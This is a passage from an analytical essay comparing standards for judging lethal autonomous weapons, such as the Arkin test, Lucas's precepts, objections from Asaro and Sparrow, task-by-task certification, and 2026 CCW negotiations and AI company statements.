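### A competent and careful soldier

Some of a soldier's tasks are enough like emergency braking that a regulator could specify them in the same way. The best candidates are short tasks with an observable result and little disagreement about what counts as failure.

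| Task | What a regulator could write down | Where the numbers could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasing fire when someone clearly surrenders | maximum time and number of shots after the gesture | exercises with trained soldiers |
| Warning an approaching driver | distance, brightness and number of signals | trials with ordinary drivers |
| Defending a ship against missiles | speed and altitude limits, and checks for civilian aircraft | radar records and air traffic data |
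| Checking a target before a planned strike | number of sources, age of the intelligence and minimum time watching | reviews of past strikes |

Ceasing fire is probably the closest match. Shooting someone who has clearly surrendered is unlawful whatever the military advantage, so the regulator does not need to weigh lives against gains. Researchers could have actors drop their rifles and raise their hands during an exercise, then measure how quickly trained soldiers stop firing. Suppose a competent soldier takes one second. With a gun that fires ten rounds a second, that would mean ten more rounds after someone surrendering raised his hands. If a machine could react in 0.3 seconds, the regulator could limit it to three rounds. The gesture would have to be clear, though, and the regulator would need a separate rule for wounded people who cannot raise their arms.

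In the checkpoint task, the warnings are easier to specify than the decision to fire. A regulator could require the machine to flash a light when a car is 100 metres away, sound a horn at 70 and lower a barrier at 40. Trials with ordinary drivers would show how many notice each signal and how far they travel before stopping. If a car breaks through the barrier, the machine needs a rule for how likely an attack must be before it fires, and measuring human reaction times cannot supply that rule.

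For a planned strike, the regulator could require two independent sources, one of them less than an hour old, and at least 30 minutes of watching the building. These would have to be minimums, because a force that can safely watch for longer may have a legal duty to do so. They would apply only when there is time to meet them.

A government could forbid any strike on a headquarters that is expected to kill more than 50 civilians, and an engineer could program that limit as easily as a reaction time. Researchers can check a reaction time of 0.75 seconds against real drivers, but no experiment could show whether the right limit is 50 deaths, 5 or none.

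## Objections to the comparison and the standards proposed instead

Even if engineers overcame these difficulties and built a machine that broke the law less often than soldiers do, many critics would oppose using it. Some think a person should make any decision to kill, so matching human behaviour is not enough. Others think human behaviour is too low a standard, or doubt that anyone can compare people and machines except on narrow tasks. Each objection leads to a different standard for judging these weapons.

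### Lucas and the Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine succeeds if the judge cannot tell which is which. Lucas compares the Arkin test with this game. He holds that a robot has done enough when its behaviour is "indistinguishable from (let alone better than) human behavior" in a given context. The tester need not decide whether the robot has a conscience, just as Turing's judge need not decide whether the machine has thoughts. This fits Lucas's view that robots need to comply with the law, not to be ethical.

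The comparison explains why Lucas ignores what happens inside the machine, but it is a poor guide to what counts as a pass. Suppose soldiers and machines each commit five unlawful shootings a year at the same gate. The soldiers' shootings all follow the death of a comrade, while the machines' victims are all carrying umbrellas. Anyone who read the incident reports could tell them apart, so the machines would fail Turing's game but pass the Arkin test. A machine that never broke the law would be even easier to spot. It would still pass under Lucas's phrase "let alone better than", but then only the number of violations matters, not whether anyone could mistake the machine for a soldier.

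Lucas also holds that machines cannot commit war crimes, since they lack beliefs, intentions and desires, and that people answer for what machines do. Under his Precept 8, when a machine malfunctions despite its developers' due care, product liability law applies and the victims receive compensation. Under Precept 9, developers who skip safety tests or falsify the results can face prosecution for war crimes. If a carefully tested machine kills a family through a rare fault, the relatives may therefore receive money but never see anyone convicted, whereas a soldier who murders a family can stand trial. Under the Arkin test, the two killings count equally, though the relatives may not see them as equal.

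### Judgement, reasons and respect

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he objects to treating the soldier and the robot as "black boxes" and calling whichever makes fewer mistakes the more ethical. Counting mistakes may show that a machine performs well, but it cannot show that the machine ought to make decisions about life and death.

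Asaro's case against letting machines decide begins with the law. Applying the principle of distinction, which separates civilians from combatants, can require a good deal of interpretation. Under Red Cross guidance, a civilian becomes a lawful target by taking a direct part in the fighting. The civilian's act must be likely to cause sufficiently serious harm, cause it directly, and aim to help one side against the other. Suppose a farmer fires at soldiers who have broken into his house to kill his family. He keeps his protection from attack because he is defending his family against unlawful violence. A camera outside shows a man in ordinary clothes shooting at soldiers, and an attacker has to work out why he is shooting. Asaro concludes that the law obliges combatants to consider the lives they may take, rather than prescribing a calculation, and that a machine that reaches the right answer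 has not fulfilled that duty for them.

Asaro compares this with a trial. Defendants have a right to ask other people to reconsider how a rule applies to them, so no level of accuracy would justify replacing the judge with a program. He extends this to war, arguing that nobody may take a life without an informed and considered human decision in each use of force.

The comparison with a trial is weaker than it looks, because a defendant can speak, call witnesses and appeal, while a man in a gunsight can do none of these things, whether a soldier or a machine is aiming. Armies also kill lawfully without considering each victim, as when artillery shells a trench. If the decision to shell a whole trench is specific enough, an officer's decision to send a machine to destroy any tank in a certain valley tonight may be too. Asaro accepts that mines and some automatic defences already work without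 a human decision to fire, and he would let treaty negotiators debate exemptions for systems such as missile defences. His principle applies most clearly when a machine chooses among people no officer had in mind.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), give two other arguments. They doubt that any list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules could not reproduce it. They add that even a machine that made the same decisions as a good soldier would not make them for the right reasons. Their example is a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of a group he hates. He obeys every rule and kills only combatants, but something still seems wrong with sending him.

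Most people would probably prefer a decent soldier to a racist one with the same record. But the racist acts for bad reasons, while a machine of the kind these philosophers imagine acts for none, which makes it more like an artillery shell than a murderer. They conclude only that the machine's decisions would be deficient in at least one respect. That is a good reason to choose a human soldier over the machine when both would do equally well, but a much weaker one if the soldier would shoot more civilians.

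Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who founded the committee with Asaro, asks what could be wrong with a machine that made no mistakes. In *Robots and Respect*, he starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, people must treat those they attack as persons. An attacker does this partly by asking whether someone is a civilian with a right not to be a target, and it seems that nobody asks this when a robot selects the target.

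Sparrow then raises a serious objection to his own argument. An officer who launches a cruise missile rarely knows whom it will kill, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If the officer with the missile can still respect the victims as persons, so can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon. Sparrow replies that what expresses contempt is partly a matter of social convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse, for example, causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots authorised to kill, and infers that using them would be disrespectful. He admits that the theoretical case is weaker than some critics have claimed, but thinks it is strong enough to support a ban.

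But leaving a corpse alone endangers no one, whereas banning a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers may lead to more deaths. Public attitudes could also change. If people in a besieged town learned that machines had shot far fewer of their neighbours than soldiers had, they might think it disrespectful to send soldiers.

### A conflict in Lucas's own list

Lucas credits Asaro with the idea behind his Precept 6, which forbids delegating the decision to attack with lethal force "solely to an unmanned system in the absence of human oversight". Yet under Precept 5, a force may use a machine that passes the Arkin test "alongside or substituted for human agents".

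The precepts are compatible if oversight means that someone watches and can intervene. For example, twenty machines could replace twenty sentries while one officer in a bunker supervises them and can switch any of them off. The precepts conflict if oversight means approving every attack, because a machine that waits for approval has not replaced the person who decides. The words "solely" and "oversight" suggest the first, weaker reading. But Precept 6 would then offer little protection, because an officer with twenty screens may have no time to stop a shot.

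Even the weaker reading can conflict with the duty in the second half of Precept 5. Sparrow notes that submarines have to operate without communications to avoid detection. If an unmanned submarine would comply with the law better than a crew and keep sailors out of danger, Precept 5 would morally require using it, but Precept 6 would forbid this because nobody could oversee the submarine. Lucas does not say which precept takes priority.

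Precept 7 adds to the confusion by requiring developers to comply with Precepts 1 to 5, but not with Precept 6. This may be a drafting error, since Precept 8 also refers to the definition of due care in "Precept 6", although it is in Precept 7. The mismatch suggests that Lucas inserted the rule on oversight late and did not update the cross-references.

### What human approval would cost

Defenders of the Arkin test can make a powerful argument that if a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, anyone who still insists on human decisions owes the additional victims a justification. Sparrow agrees that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for the machine if consequences are what matters.

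Asaro answers that a machine better than soldiers at recognising civilians could advise a person, who would still decide whether to fire. Forces can also move that person away from the danger, which removes much of the fear that causes mistakes. He adds that the person must have time to think, proper training and enough information, and must answer for the decision. Someone who only presses a button to confirm each name on a list may be "no better than an automaton". By that standard, the 20 seconds that staff reportedly spent on each target from the Lavender system would hardly count as human judgement.

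Asaro's answer works when the person approving each shot has enough time and a working link to the weapon. In an invented example, a force has to guard a bridge. Infantry commit 20 unlawful shootings per 1,000 engagements, and an autonomous gun acting alone commits 10. If an officer must approve every shot the gun proposes, he stops 4 of the 10, which leaves 6. An officer who can only refuse shots cannot add to the gun's violations, although he may let some attackers through.

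Now suppose the enemy jams the link in a quarter of the engagements. A force that insists on human decisions sends infantry in those cases, and its overall rate rises to 9.5 unlawful shootings per 1,000. If the gun acted alone only when the link was down, the rate would be 7. If the enemy jammed the link in more than about 29 per cent of engagements, insisting on human decisions would lead to more unlawful shootings than always letting the gun act alone.

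Critics have to justify the difference between 9.5 and 7. Appealing to the dignity of the people who die does not seem sufficient. Enemy soldiers attacking the bridge may die whether a person or a machine decides to fire, and the additional victims of the infantry's mistakes have no less dignity than those soldiers.

A better justification is that autonomous weapons could cause harm outside the engagements that a tester counts. Asaro warns that they could start or escalate a conflict without any political leader intending it. He compares this with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading systems helped to drive the Dow Jones index down by about 1,000 points. If autonomous guns on both banks of a river respond to each other's fire, a false alarm could become a battle before anyone is awake to stop it. A few wars started in this way could kill far more people than better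 marksmanship saved. But critics need evidence that such weapons would raise the risk of war, just as defenders need evidence about violations. The objection is also much weaker against a gun guarding one bridge in a war that has already begun.

### A higher standard than ordinary soldiers

Sparrow also thinks Arkin set the standard too low. He suggests that when innocent lives are at stake, the right standard for avoiding deliberate or negligent attacks on civilians may be "perfection". A soldier who wrongfully kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by pointing out that others kill three. Soldiers are able and free to obey the law, so it is reasonable to expect perfect compliance, even if they seldom achieve it. Asaro adds that although people excuse some of what soldiers do under extreme stress, those excuses should not become the standard for a machine.

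This is convincing as a judgement of the soldier. But his commander must send someone or something, and can expect occasional violations either way. If expected violations rule out using machines, they seem to rule out using infantry too, which is why Heller accuses critics of comparing machines with an idealised human.

One possible answer is that soldiers choose their crimes and bear the blame for them, whereas the people who built or sent a machine are responsible for its violations. That distinction makes sense for a soldier who shoots a prisoner in anger. It is much less persuasive for a frightened recruit who mistakes an umbrella for a rifle, since he did not choose the mistake any more than a machine would.

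Some defenders appeal to the preferences of the people at risk. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow calls such consent coerced, because the civilians had to choose between two threats they had done nothing to bring about. He is right that their preference cannot justify attacking in the first place. But if a lawful attack is going ahead anyway, their preference about how to carry it out still deserves weight, just as a patient who did not choose to be ill can still choose between treatments.

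One way to raise the standard is to compare the machine with every available means of attack instead of only with soldiers. Lucas's Precept 4 requires this comparison, since it obliges a force to use the most compliant means available. Lucas also applies the precept beyond robots. If a cyberattack and a bomb would achieve equivalent effects, but the cyberattack would do less damage, the force must use the cyberattack.

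Applied to the bridge, the standards lead to different choices.

| Standard | Permitted when the link works | Permitted when the enemy jams it |
|---|---|---|
| Arkin test | infantry, gun alone, or gun with approval | infantry or gun alone |
| Most compliant means available (Precept 4) | gun with approval | gun alone |
| Human decision for every attack | infantry or gun with approval | infantry |
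| No unlawful shootings at all | none of them | none of them |

When the link works, the gun acting alone passes the Arkin test because it does better than the infantry, but Precept 4 rules it out because the gun with an officer does better still. Lucas describes Precept 5 as "in keeping with Precept 4", yet Precept 5 permits a machine whenever it matches human agents, even if the force has a better option. Precept 4 is the more protective rule here, and it is close to the existing duty to choose the means of attack that does the least harm to civilians. A force could treat the Arkin test as a minimum requirement and then use Precept 4 to choose among the options that meet it.

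Precept 4 also has a weakness, because the best available option may still be terrible. If using infantry would result in 200 unlawful shootings per 1,000 engagements and using the gun would result in 150, the precept selects the gun. An army can also limit the available options by never buying anything better.

To prevent this, a government could set an absolute limit that does not depend on how soldiers behave. The law already requires every attack to be lawful, but a rule for approving machines also needs a figure for the tolerable risk of violations, because no number of successful trials can prove that a machine will never commit one. The government might require fewer than 1 violation in 10,000 engagements.

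But somebody would have to explain why the limit is 1 in 10,000. Suppose soldiers commit a violation in 1 engagement in 500 and a machine in 1 in 5,000. The machine fails to meet the limit, so the army sends soldiers, who break the law ten times as often. The defenders' challenge is strongest in this case, and the rule seems hard to justify.

An absolute limit is easier to justify when the army can postpone or abandon the attack. The Arkin test compares two ways of attacking, on the assumption that one of them will go ahead. But if neither soldiers nor machines can raid a crowded market without a serious risk of unlawful killings, the right decision may be to leave the market alone, and an absolute limit allows for that. It is a poor rule for defending a hospital that is already under fire, because patients could die if the army does nothing.

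### Certification for stated tasks

Even people who accept human performance as a standard may doubt that a general comparison makes sense. Like Heller, Sparrow expects machines to do far better in the air and at sea than in cities, and a single score for "complying with the law" would hide this difference.

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes replacing the demand for "meaningful human control" with one for "meaningful human certification". In her work on automation more generally, she argues that machines suit tasks that depend on practised skill or clear rules, and do badly at tasks that require knowledge and experience to deal with uncertainty. On this view, a machine is suited to holding an aircraft at a steady height but would do badly at deciding whether a crowd on a road is a funeral or a militia.

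A certificate could permit a machine to attack moving armoured vehicles in open desert, in daylight and clear air, provided it runs a particular version of its software and its crew is trained to a stated level. It would not permit an attack on a parked truck in a village.

Certification still needs a standard, because an examiner has to decide what score is good enough. Cummings would require the weapon to perform better than humans would in similar circumstances. Her proposal is therefore a stricter Arkin test for one task at a time, and it has the same problems of choosing the humans and deciding what must be similar. These choices are easier for a narrow task, though, because testers can find crews who have attacked tanks in a desert but could not assemble a fair sample of everything soldiers do.

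Certifying a machine separately for each task can also give false assurance about how it will perform in a whole attack. Suppose it recognises tanks correctly in 99 per cent of cases, detects nearby civilians in 98 per cent and recognises surrender in 95 per cent. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right only about 92 per cent of the time. In practice, the errors may not be independent, because one dust cloud may cause all three at once. The examiner therefore has to test complete attacks as well as their parts.

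Some tasks remain difficult even in a simple setting such as an empty stretch of ocean. Sparrow gives the example of a warship with a hole below the waterline, whose whole crew is working to keep it afloat. The ship no longer poses a threat, but on radar it may look the same as one that is still fighting. The certificate would have to require some way of recognising a disabled ship, or forbid a second attack until a person had looked.

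Certification also suits some machines better than others. Sparrow calls a weapon "autonomous" only if it is so complex that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. An examiner can approve a torpedo that follows a few known rules with more confidence than a system that learned its behaviour from millions of examples, because the learned system's certificate is based mainly on a sample of its past behaviour.

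Defenders of the Arkin test can accept nearly all of this. Heller, Anderson and Waxman already judge weapons setting by setting, so the absence of a general comparison does not count against them. They can still object that a machine's failures at other tasks do not justify keeping it from a well-tested task that it does better than soldiers. Asaro's objection also remains, because a certificate can show that a weapon works without showing that anyone has made a proper decision to kill.

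### What official texts require

Existing law does not compare the machine with a human. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, which Asaro quotes, obliges states to determine whether using a new weapon "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. Asaro argues that adding autonomous targeting to an already approved weapon calls for another review because it creates a new method of warfare. Article 36 does not specify how much unreliability is acceptable.

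The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. Its main rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve every shot; an officer might exercise enough judgment by choosing the area, the type of target and the time limit before switching the weapon on. The directive also requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. What counts as "appropriate" is decided case by case, and the directive does not set a human rate of violations that the machine must match.

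That policy may soon change. President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days, but the government had published no new version by late September, according to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua relaying *The Washington Post*. The scope of the rules is also in dispute, since no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

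A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has been drafting rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. Its draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would forbid states to acquire weapons they cannot use in compliance with the law of armed conflict, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". These provisions combine an absolute legal standard with a requirement for human involvement, and neither depends on how well soldiers perform.

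In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for the draft to explicitly ban systems that inherently lack human control, because a duty to maintain control does not clearly make such systems illegal. It also objected that states had deleted a requirement that the weapons' effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them.

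Small changes of wording in these talks can alter who must control what. According to a UN transcript, Greece told one meeting that it preferred the original wording but could accept "control and human judgment", where "human" no longer describes the control. Greece accepted the phrase because it was clear from the rest of the text that humans exercise the control.

The experts adopted a final text in September 2026. According to Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), which also relays the *Post*'s report, US and Russian diplomats had heavily revised the text in the last 15 hours and removed phrases requiring weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that they forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. These clauses were the closest the text came to Lucas's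 test and Asaro's principle, respectively, so the changes weakened both approaches. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

States did not agree to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for the experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. States will decide whether it is binding only after it is drafted. The conference works by consensus, so a majority could not overrule the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, or Russia, which argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous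 weapons* counts 98 supporters, but JURIST describes that count as including states that are merely open to negotiations.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter article critical of the outcome, Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal changed on the final night of the conference. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a significant step forward, but Løvold thinks states serious about new rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere.

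The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still argues that humans must keep control of weapons, however well machines perform. In August it joined the UN secretary-general in warning that "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" would cross a moral red line (The Brussels Times, *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Three days after the Geneva conference, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). A machine that passed the Arkin test could still be unacceptable by this standard if it chose human targets on its own.

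### What AI companies have said

In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Anthropic's AI models, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement that highly trained, professional troops show every day.

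The comparison here is with well-trained professionals, a higher standard than Arkin's ordinary soldier. Amodei gave no violation rate for either the troops or the models, so testers could not use his statement as a benchmark. He did not reject autonomous weapons in principle, since he said they might prove critical to national defence. Better reliability and safeguards could therefore answer Anthropic's objection, but not Asaro's.

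The contract language OpenAI published that month bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit does not compare the models with troops. Because it depends partly on government policy, a revised directive that required less human control could loosen the restriction even if the models had not improved.
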